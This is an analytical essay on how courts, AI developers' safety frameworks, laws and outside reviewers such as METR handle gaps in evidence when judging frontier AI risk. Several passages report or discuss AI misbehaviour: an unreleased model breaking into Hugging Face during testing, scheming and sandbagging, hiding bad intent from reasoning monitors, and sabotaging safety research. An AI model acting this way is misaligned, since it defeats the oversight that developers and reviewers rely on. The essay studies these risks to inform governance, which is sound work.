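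The New Jersey defendant could also point to FST, a similar program whose source code another court had ordered its owners to produce. An audit found that FST left out some uninformative genetic data, which its documentation did not reveal, and researchers later showed that this overstated the likelihood of guilt. This is a good reason for reviewers of AI safety cases to examine a test itself rather than accept the developer's description of it. The discovery was also lucky, since the defendant could use it to argue for access only because somebody had already won access to FST.

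Evidence can disappear before a case is decided. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and searched the company's training data on computers OpenAI provided. The newspaper said it had spent more than 150 hours searching when the results on one machine were erased. It blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspaper's side had used the machine. In a Canadian immigration case, an applicant wanted to see spreadsheets that officials had been routinely deleting every day. AI companies also retire old models, so the version that caused a harm may no longer be running when somebody sues.

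Cen and colleagues propose a test in three steps for judges. The judge first asks whether the claimant is unable to prove the case now but could do so with the company's access. If so, the judge compares the benefit of the requested access with its risk to the company:

requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

The baseline is the minimum access the claimant needs to reproduce the elements of the claim. In the last step, the company may offer a substitute that serves the claimant equally well.

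In a hypothetical case, the baseline has a benefit of $100,000 and a risk of $10,000, a ratio of 10. A request for a full copy of the training data might have a benefit of $500,000 and a risk of $200,000. Its ratio is only 2.5, so it fails. A request to search the data without copying it might have a benefit of $300,000 and a risk of $20,000. Its ratio is 15, so it passes. This method is weak because both sides would dispute every figure, and the company knows far more than the judge about the risk of disclosure. A nearly worthless request can also pass if it carries almost no risk, although the first step should exclude some of these.

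A company that considers its secrets too valuable to reveal could choose an adverse inference in the last step. A regulator could likewise let developers choose between showing the test results in confidence and having the reviewer assume that they were bad.

The study is better evidence of how companies resist disclosure than of how often they succeed. Cen and colleagues found their cases through prior knowledge, a casebook, news reports and legal searches, not random sampling. Many of the disputes concern older software, and the TrueAllele count covers one product. Still, the cases suggest that the burden of proof can matter more than the standard. A claimant who cannot see the evidence will lose whether the standard is 50% or 95%. Safety cases avoid much of this problem by requiring proof from the developer, who controls most of the evidence.

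### Past events and future risks

Courts usually decide whether a past event occurred, while a regulator reviewing a safety case has to judge what might happen. Even a regulator with perfect knowledge of a model might only be able to give a probability, because the harm depends partly on what users and attackers do next. Courts do sometimes judge future danger, for instance when they commit a patient to a hospital, but most rules of proof were designed for past events. In *Burden of proof*, Kaplow therefore analyzes the regulation of future conduct separately.

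The other large difference is that a court must decide. Judges can order the parties to exchange documents before a trial, but once the evidence is closed, one side has to win, even if another week of investigation would settle the question. The loser usually can't bring the same claim again with better evidence. The burden of proof exists partly so that a court can reach a decision when the evidence is inconclusive.

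A regulator can refuse approval and name the missing test, and the developer can apply again once it has the results. A strict standard therefore does less harm in a safety review than in a courtroom, as long as the developer can get the missing evidence in reasonable time. If nobody knows how to get it, the regulator is in much the same position as a judge at the end of a trial, and refusing to decide has the same effect as deciding against the developer.

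Regulators can also revise an approval, which makes it less risky to approve a model on incomplete evidence. They can require monitoring, limit the number of users, or withdraw permission after an incident. Courts have fewer options after a final verdict, although money could in principle repair the loss from a wrong award of damages. Monitoring and compensation would be of little use after a catastrophe, or once a developer had published a dangerous model's weights.

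## What developers' frameworks and the law require when evidence is incomplete

AI developers usually decide for themselves whether the evidence for safety is good enough, whereas in aviation and nuclear power a regulator decides. Each developer does this under a frontier safety framework that it wrote itself. The framework sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and on what evidence. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

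### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was the company's current policy in early December 2026. OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. The table's last row describes the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* compares who decides at each company.

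| Company | What the company must show | Who decides | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For the whole industry, it recommends a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. For itself, it promises a published assessment of the remaining risk and of whether the benefits justify it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic reports the uncertainty and weighs it. It must delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
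| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, before release for High capability and also during development for Critical capability | Company leaders, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee | OpenAI has in practice applied the safeguards for the higher level |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case shows that the risk from each critical capability is acceptable | Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council | The company sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level and prepares a response once a model reaches it |

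None of the three companies attaches a probability to these standards, so two people at OpenAI could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a safeguard "sufficiently" minimises a risk. An employee or board member of the company would settle the disagreement.

The wording can also determine whether uncertainty counts as a reason for caution. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce that risk. If staff were unsure whether the model would enable an attack, they could continue developing it. Anthropic had adopted the opposite rule in October 2024, requiring a positive case that each model was far enough below a dangerous level of capability.

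### Treating a model as dangerous when nobody can rule it out

Under a rule like Anthropic's, a developer may have to treat a model as dangerous without having shown that it is. This is precautionary classification, and it has four steps:

1. The developer defines a dangerous capability, such as giving significant help to someone with a basic science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. It also chooses the safeguards that a model with this capability would need.
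2. Evaluators test a new model and try to show that it is clearly below that level.
3. If they cannot show this, because results are ambiguous or a test is missing, the developer handles the model as if it had the capability.
4. The developer applies the stronger safeguards, checks that they work, and may then release the model. It can lift the classification if later tests are reassuring.

Anthropic first activated a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level 3") in May 2025, on the day it released Claude Opus 4. It had been able to rule out dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for every earlier model. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that requires these safeguards. They included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and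 tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks for the user. OpenAI defined High capability as the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it classified the agent as High and released it with the matching safeguards.

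The same approach had larger consequences for Astra in 2026, because OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models also apply during development. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run and about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It also began monitoring the model's activity at every token (a word or part of one), with a system that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI still released Astra after confirming that it was Critical.

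In all three cases, incomplete evidence led to stronger safeguards but did not bar release. An all-or-nothing rule would have delayed the release of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent until someone had determined what they could do.

A graded standard can justify this policy. Let q be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, L the expected loss if it has it and the developer releases it without safeguards, f the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. Applying them is worthwhile when

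q × f × L > C

If the possible loss (L) is 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards (C), and the safeguards would prevent 90% of that loss, the developer should apply them whenever the probability of the loss (q) is above about 0.11%. It is therefore sensible to apply safeguards when a developer cannot rule out the danger, provided they cost little compared with the possible harm. Abandoning a useful model on the same grounds would be a much harsher response.

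The developer then has to show that the safeguards work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. Safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm leave the same expected loss as a 3% chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. To match the 0.1% limit used earlier, they would have to prevent about 99.7% of the harm. Anthropic expects its safeguards against weapons misuse to meet the recommendation it makes for the whole industry, but does not guarantee this because attackers keep adapting. A developer who cannot establish a model's capabilities may find it just as hard to establish whether the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

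Precautionary classification also fails when a developer is confident and wrong, because it applies only when the developer has doubts. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated its capabilities.

Developers can apply the same caution to single test results. A model may refuse a dangerous task in a capability test, leaving evaluators unsure whether it could have completed the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, notes that OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. It scores 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% if they count as successes, so the choice decides the classification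 if the threshold is 40%. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible but objects that the company's published account of the model does not distinguish this choice from a purely technical one.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy has moved in stages from fixed requirements to written arguments. Until October 2024, staff had to use tests chosen in advance and keep a set margin between a model and the dangerous level. According to the changelog in the current policy, Anthropic replaced the tests with the positive case described above because predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and it dropped the margin because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine its size. The second reason is awkward, since weaker knowledge would normally justify a larger margin.

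On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. That reasoning may be right, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it activated ASL-3. Under DO-178C, an aircraft manufacturer has no comparable freedom to revise an objective just before it applies.

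Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still made a general public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In principle, a developer that could not show its safeguards were good enough would have to stop. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment.

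Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list still puts the burden of proof on developers. For example, a developer whose models could sabotage its work should make a strong argument that the models will not do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these industry-wide recommendations alone.

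Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's policy still requires delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it must delay until it matches their protections.

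Under these conditions, neither duty to delay applies if Anthropic lacks evidence about its competitors, whereas in a safety case, a developer that lacks evidence about its own model cannot proceed. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in one of these situations and will have to use its judgement.

Opinions about the revision differ. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. It adds that the result depends on how Anthropic implements the change and how other companies react. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not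 a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

GovAI's argument is right about promises a company is certain to break. A promise the company would probably keep is more useful, because employees can appeal to it when a release date is close. The critics' concern about commercial pressure is also reasonable, since Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November.

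Anthropic can still pause by choice. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its policy had said since April that it might pause even where no commitment required it. This is evidence that the company was still willing to pause after dropping the commitment. But outsiders cannot rely on a voluntary pause as they could on a commitment.

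### What "low" risk means in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, it has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits of training or releasing the models justify that risk. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. But it doesn't promise to keep the risk below any particular level.

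Anthropic's August 2026 report is organised much like a safety case. Its chapter on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, defends eight main claims. One is that the company's list of threats is sufficient, which is a side condition for the rest. The report also lists limitations, which correspond to a safety case's residual doubts. For example, models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger.

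The claims themselves are graded in words. Expected harm from known misalignment is rated "low". Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is rated "very unlikely", and if it existed, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

"Low" in the first of these claims describes expected harm, which is the chance of an event multiplied by its severity. A one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths and a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths both have an expected toll of ten deaths. A regulator would need to know the probability behind an expected harm to apply probability limits like those in *Affirmative safety*.

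The claim that unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four subclaims. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current models each support a rating of "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and the details of how Anthropic trained the current models each support a rating of "somewhat unlikely". No subclaim alone supports "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how independent the four are.

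Suppose, with invented figures, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the four arguments fail independently, the remaining doubt is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5%

If the arguments overlap completely, the figure is 20%. Some overlap seems probable, since one deceptive model could mislead several kinds of investigation. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 60%, up to 40% of such cases could still end in catastrophe, making the overall risk as much as 0.2% with independent arguments and 8% with complete overlap. Anthropic may have far smaller figures in mind, but the wording is so vague that readers need the numbers to compare the risk with a limit.

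The chapter also includes a review of the assessment, written by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. Such a review could find errors of reasoning, but it is weak evidence on whether models like Claude are hiding something. Anthropic's policy reflects the wider problem by recommending very high standards of evidence once AI can automate research, including a careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

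Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if a comparison with competitors is a major part of the argument. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, and some outsiders see it too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

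A decision in November 2026 shows how much depends on how a threshold is defined. Anthropic's policy treats automated research as a dangerous capability if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally became nine times better in a year by some measure, they would have to become 81 times better. Anthropic had already revised this threshold in April and July, and described it as difficult to make measurable.

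On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider its Claude Mythos 5.2 model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns the company's progress and the other a single model.

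Anthropic treated uncertainty differently in the two statements. It acted on a forecast for Mythos 5.2, which was more cautious than its approach to Opus 4, when it responded to what a finished model might already be able to do. But it did not treat uncertainty alone as a reason to count Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold. This could matter in practice because the policy requires full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret such rules. As with Opus 4, the plans tied to the threshold add safeguards, such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical development work, but do not ban release.

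### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's move towards written arguments applies to training, before any decision about release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". Its reason for not promising more is that new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

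A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The documentation must cover how training avoids teaching bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

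The dissenting report is a search for defeaters, and having someone outside the training team write it should help, since people have trouble finding flaws in their own arguments. The veto makes approval harder to get: if three leaders would each independently approve a weak case 50% of the time, all three would approve it only 12.5% of the time. Leaders who share the same information and launch date will not be that independent.

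One part of the guidelines is closer to an all-or-nothing rule. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically, however strong the rest of the documentation is. The company must also be ready to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security flaw. These rules can be strict because a pause is a small setback compared with abandoning a model, and because staff can usually end it by investigating the alert.

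The reviewers still have no standard for how convincing the argument must be, so they can veto a run over a small gap or approve one with a large gap. OpenAI was implementing the guidelines when it published them and expected to keep changing them. It is working on a framework to turn them into formal rules.

### Duties to disclose and duties to prove

A law can require a developer to disclose what evidence it has, or to show that its evidence is good enough. The difference matters most when evidence is missing. A developer that has never tested for novel cyberattacks can meet the first requirement by saying so, but to meet the second it has to explain why the risk is acceptable anyway.

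European rules come closest to requiring developers to prove that a model's risks are acceptable. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter promises to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic (very large-scale) risks are acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them.

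The Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that evaluators failed to draw out a model's full ability. For example, if a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it scores 60% on a biology test, but thinks better prompting might add 15 points, it should apply those safeguards from 45%. A company that searches properly for qualified outside evaluators and finds none may continue without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is close to a purely graded standard, but the Code lets the company decide how much the missing evidence should count.

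The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena objects that companies still have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. For example, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway and relied mainly on its alignment. Lena thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic at the present pace of change, and instead proposes a public list, controlled by the regulator, of the points where developers make such judgements, so that officials can compare and challenge companies' choices.

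California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. A developer can therefore comply while disclosing a gap in its evidence, but may face a penalty of up to $1 million if it conceals the gap.

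The law makes a company's own promises binding. Skipping a trial with human novices is a violation if the developer's framework includes such trials before every release, but it may be lawful if the framework requires only "appropriate evaluations". That gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, although critics can then more easily see how little the company has promised.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's reliance on disclosure. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to reduce this problem by producing evidence that later laws can use, with government bodies able to check what companies disclose. The report accepts that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject and that California needs better ways to evaluate models. This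 is a reasonable defence of disclosure as a first step, but it does not explain what an official should do about a model whose developer has disclosed that an important test is missing.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments that the governor negotiated removed that prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Even under the original wording, the state would have had to show that a risk was unreasonable, so a developer with little evidence either way might have been safer from prosecution than one whose tests had revealed a danger.

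Companies can comply with several of these laws through one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European rules. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary and which OpenAI began to rewrite three months later, therefore also shapes how the company complies with the law.

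Britain, where the formal safety case began, has neither duty for frontier AI. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices the institute considers most urgent, because AI progress had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk and dangers were appearing earlier, during development. The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hoped to establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. This left a gap in the outside evidence, and British law gave nobody the power to close it.

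## What outside reviewers and auditors do with gaps

Outside reviewers can rarely make an AI company fill a gap in its evidence. They can ask for what is missing, look for other evidence, report less confidence, or decline to reach a conclusion. Reviewers of AI companies have done all four since 2025, and financial auditors follow detailed rules for choosing among them.

### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

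In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of this case. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, the soundness-first method that Bloomfield helped to create.

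DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. It also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, and supports this claim with tests of both.

With this structure, the argument can still hold if it is wrong about one ability. A hypothetical reviewer who is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks awareness would be 96% sure that it lacks at least one, if the two doubts are independent. The doubts would not be independent if the model had deliberately underperformed on both sets of tests. The 96% would also mean little if a model could do severe harm without these abilities.

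The reviewers found little support for the first part. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. It described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the model to employees.

The reviewers also looked for counterexamples and found two cases in which faulty software caused large losses without stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

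The CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's loss were both accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Still, the CrowdStrike outage shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do severe harm. A saboteur who needed only one such change would not have to stay hidden afterwards.

For the second part, the reviewers asked whether the tests measured the right abilities, whether the model had really done badly on them, and whether a poor result would carry over to real use. They graded the support for narrow and broad versions of each claim:

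| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| Current models do not reliably show the particular aware behaviours that DeepMind tested | Moderate |
| They lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The reviewers chose words over numbers because they thought any probabilities would be highly subjective and because the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine it from different angles, but that the results "were not directly useful".

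### Stopping before the confidence score

The reviewers did not combine these grades into an overall level of confidence, because Assurance 2.0 leaves scoring until last and this argument still had many open defeaters. DeepMind had listed some of them and expected the case to hold in the near future despite them. But it had not estimated the risk they posed or explained why that risk was acceptable, so the reviewers would not treat them as residual doubts.

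Some gaps were omissions that DeepMind could probably have fixed quickly. It had not defined severe harm, or said whether the "model" included the tools and long-term memory it might have when deployed. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Other gaps were much harder to close. DeepMind had no proof that the model was not sandbagging, and the reviewers doubted that behavioural tests alone could ever give enough assurance for such a critical system.

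Many of these problems were obvious on a first reading. The reviewers write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. As it was, DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers wrote their own definition of severe harm and worked out for themselves how the model might cause it.

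An early rejection of this kind is a request to resubmit, which DeepMind could have done with little effort if it already had the information. An all-or-nothing rule therefore works well here, since nobody can weigh the evidence for a claim without knowing what the claim covers. It would work badly for sandbagging, because DeepMind could not have fixed that gap by sending another document.

The reviewers tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, to counter the authors' bias towards their own case. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it only as research. If it was research, many of the omissions are unremarkable. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing frontier models, and wrote that its gaps "reflect the current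 state of the field". That is a good reason not to single out DeepMind, but it does not make the model safer.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, gives a verdict on the overall risk. For each main claim, its reviewers ask whether Anthropic has provided enough information, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether they agree with it, so they can agree with a claim even if they think Anthropic has argued for it badly. They call a problem "critical" only if it makes them significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. A "significant" problem adds real uncertainty but does not overturn that conclusion.

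METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed. But METR was uncertain about one of the four main claims behind the rating, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR expected models to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial.

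A weak claim like this need not defeat the conclusion, because several things have to go wrong before the model causes a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that training gave the model dangerous goals with probability 5%, that the assessment would miss such goals 10% of the time, and that a model with undetected goals would then cause a catastrophe 2% of the time. The risk is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.01%

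If the assessment would miss dangerous goals half the time, the risk rises fivefold to 0.05%, which someone might still call very low. METR also had a significant objection to the claim that the model's limited abilities would make ambitious sabotage very difficult, so more than one of these figures could be too optimistic.

In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but rejected Anthropic's evidence, which was mainly a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. As METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out, that answer is compatible with any probability from zero to 50%,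 so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

The result was also not unanimous at first. Three employees thought the model was likely to become such a replacement, and two thought it already could be one. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR had repeated that all five changed their answers, but it later learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected the company to correct its report.

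METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more and would probably have called some of the problems critical.

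METR therefore rates a gap as more or less serious depending on what other evidence exists. This graded standard suits someone who wants to know how dangerous the model is. It is less suited to judging whether Anthropic had good grounds for its decision, since METR found some of the best evidence elsewhere. Before a model's release, when the decision matters most, a reviewer also has no months of public use to count as evidence. Public use is good evidence that a model cannot automate research, because many people would like it to, but it is weaker evidence about sabotage, because a scheming model might wait for a better opportunity.

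### Asking for what is missing

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR closed some gaps by sending Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic also shared an unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of what it writes, which would make monitoring less reliable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who only lowered their confidence to account for the missing information would not have learned this.

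Over the whole review, the number of significant problems fell from six to three and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine. To check whether Anthropic's answers were true, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

METR's March 2026 review covered a scan that Anthropic had run on its training tasks to find any that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Those tasks might have differed from the rest, so the results for the other 96% could not rule out a problem in them. Anthropic's staff did a basic check of the unscanned tasks and found that they looked no more worrying than the others. METR said that this substantially reduced its uncertainty, and it recorded only a minor problem.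 Anthropic would have failed under an all-or-nothing rule that required a complete scan.

### Evidence that only the reviewer may see

Reviewers sometimes see evidence that the public does not. When a company redacts a report, METR considers what kind of material the company removed, whether the stated reason is accurate, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighs the public's interest in knowing, and whether the removed text affects any of METR's disagreements. In March 2026, METR judged Anthropic's five redactions broadly reasonable, though it thought part of one passage could have been public.

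The withheld evidence mattered much more in November, when METR reviewed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

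METR had access to the private report, so it could check how Anthropic had summarised it. The public version, released in August, put the speed-up from AI below twofold, the threshold for automated research in the company's policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

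Until autumn 2026, Anthropic could also veto the publication of METR's reviews. It still had that right over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, but did not use it or redact anything. A company with a veto could let readers see only the reviews it likes. Anthropic had reduced this risk in the spring by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if the review never appeared.

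On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can redact confidential information, and METR may disclose when Anthropic does so.

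### How financial auditors report an incomplete record

Financial auditors have standard ways to report that evidence is missing. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives one of four opinions. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts are fair in every way that matters to the people who use them. When the auditor cannot give one, the choice depends on what went wrong and how far it spreads:

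| | The problem matters but is limited | The problem matters and is widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor finds that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

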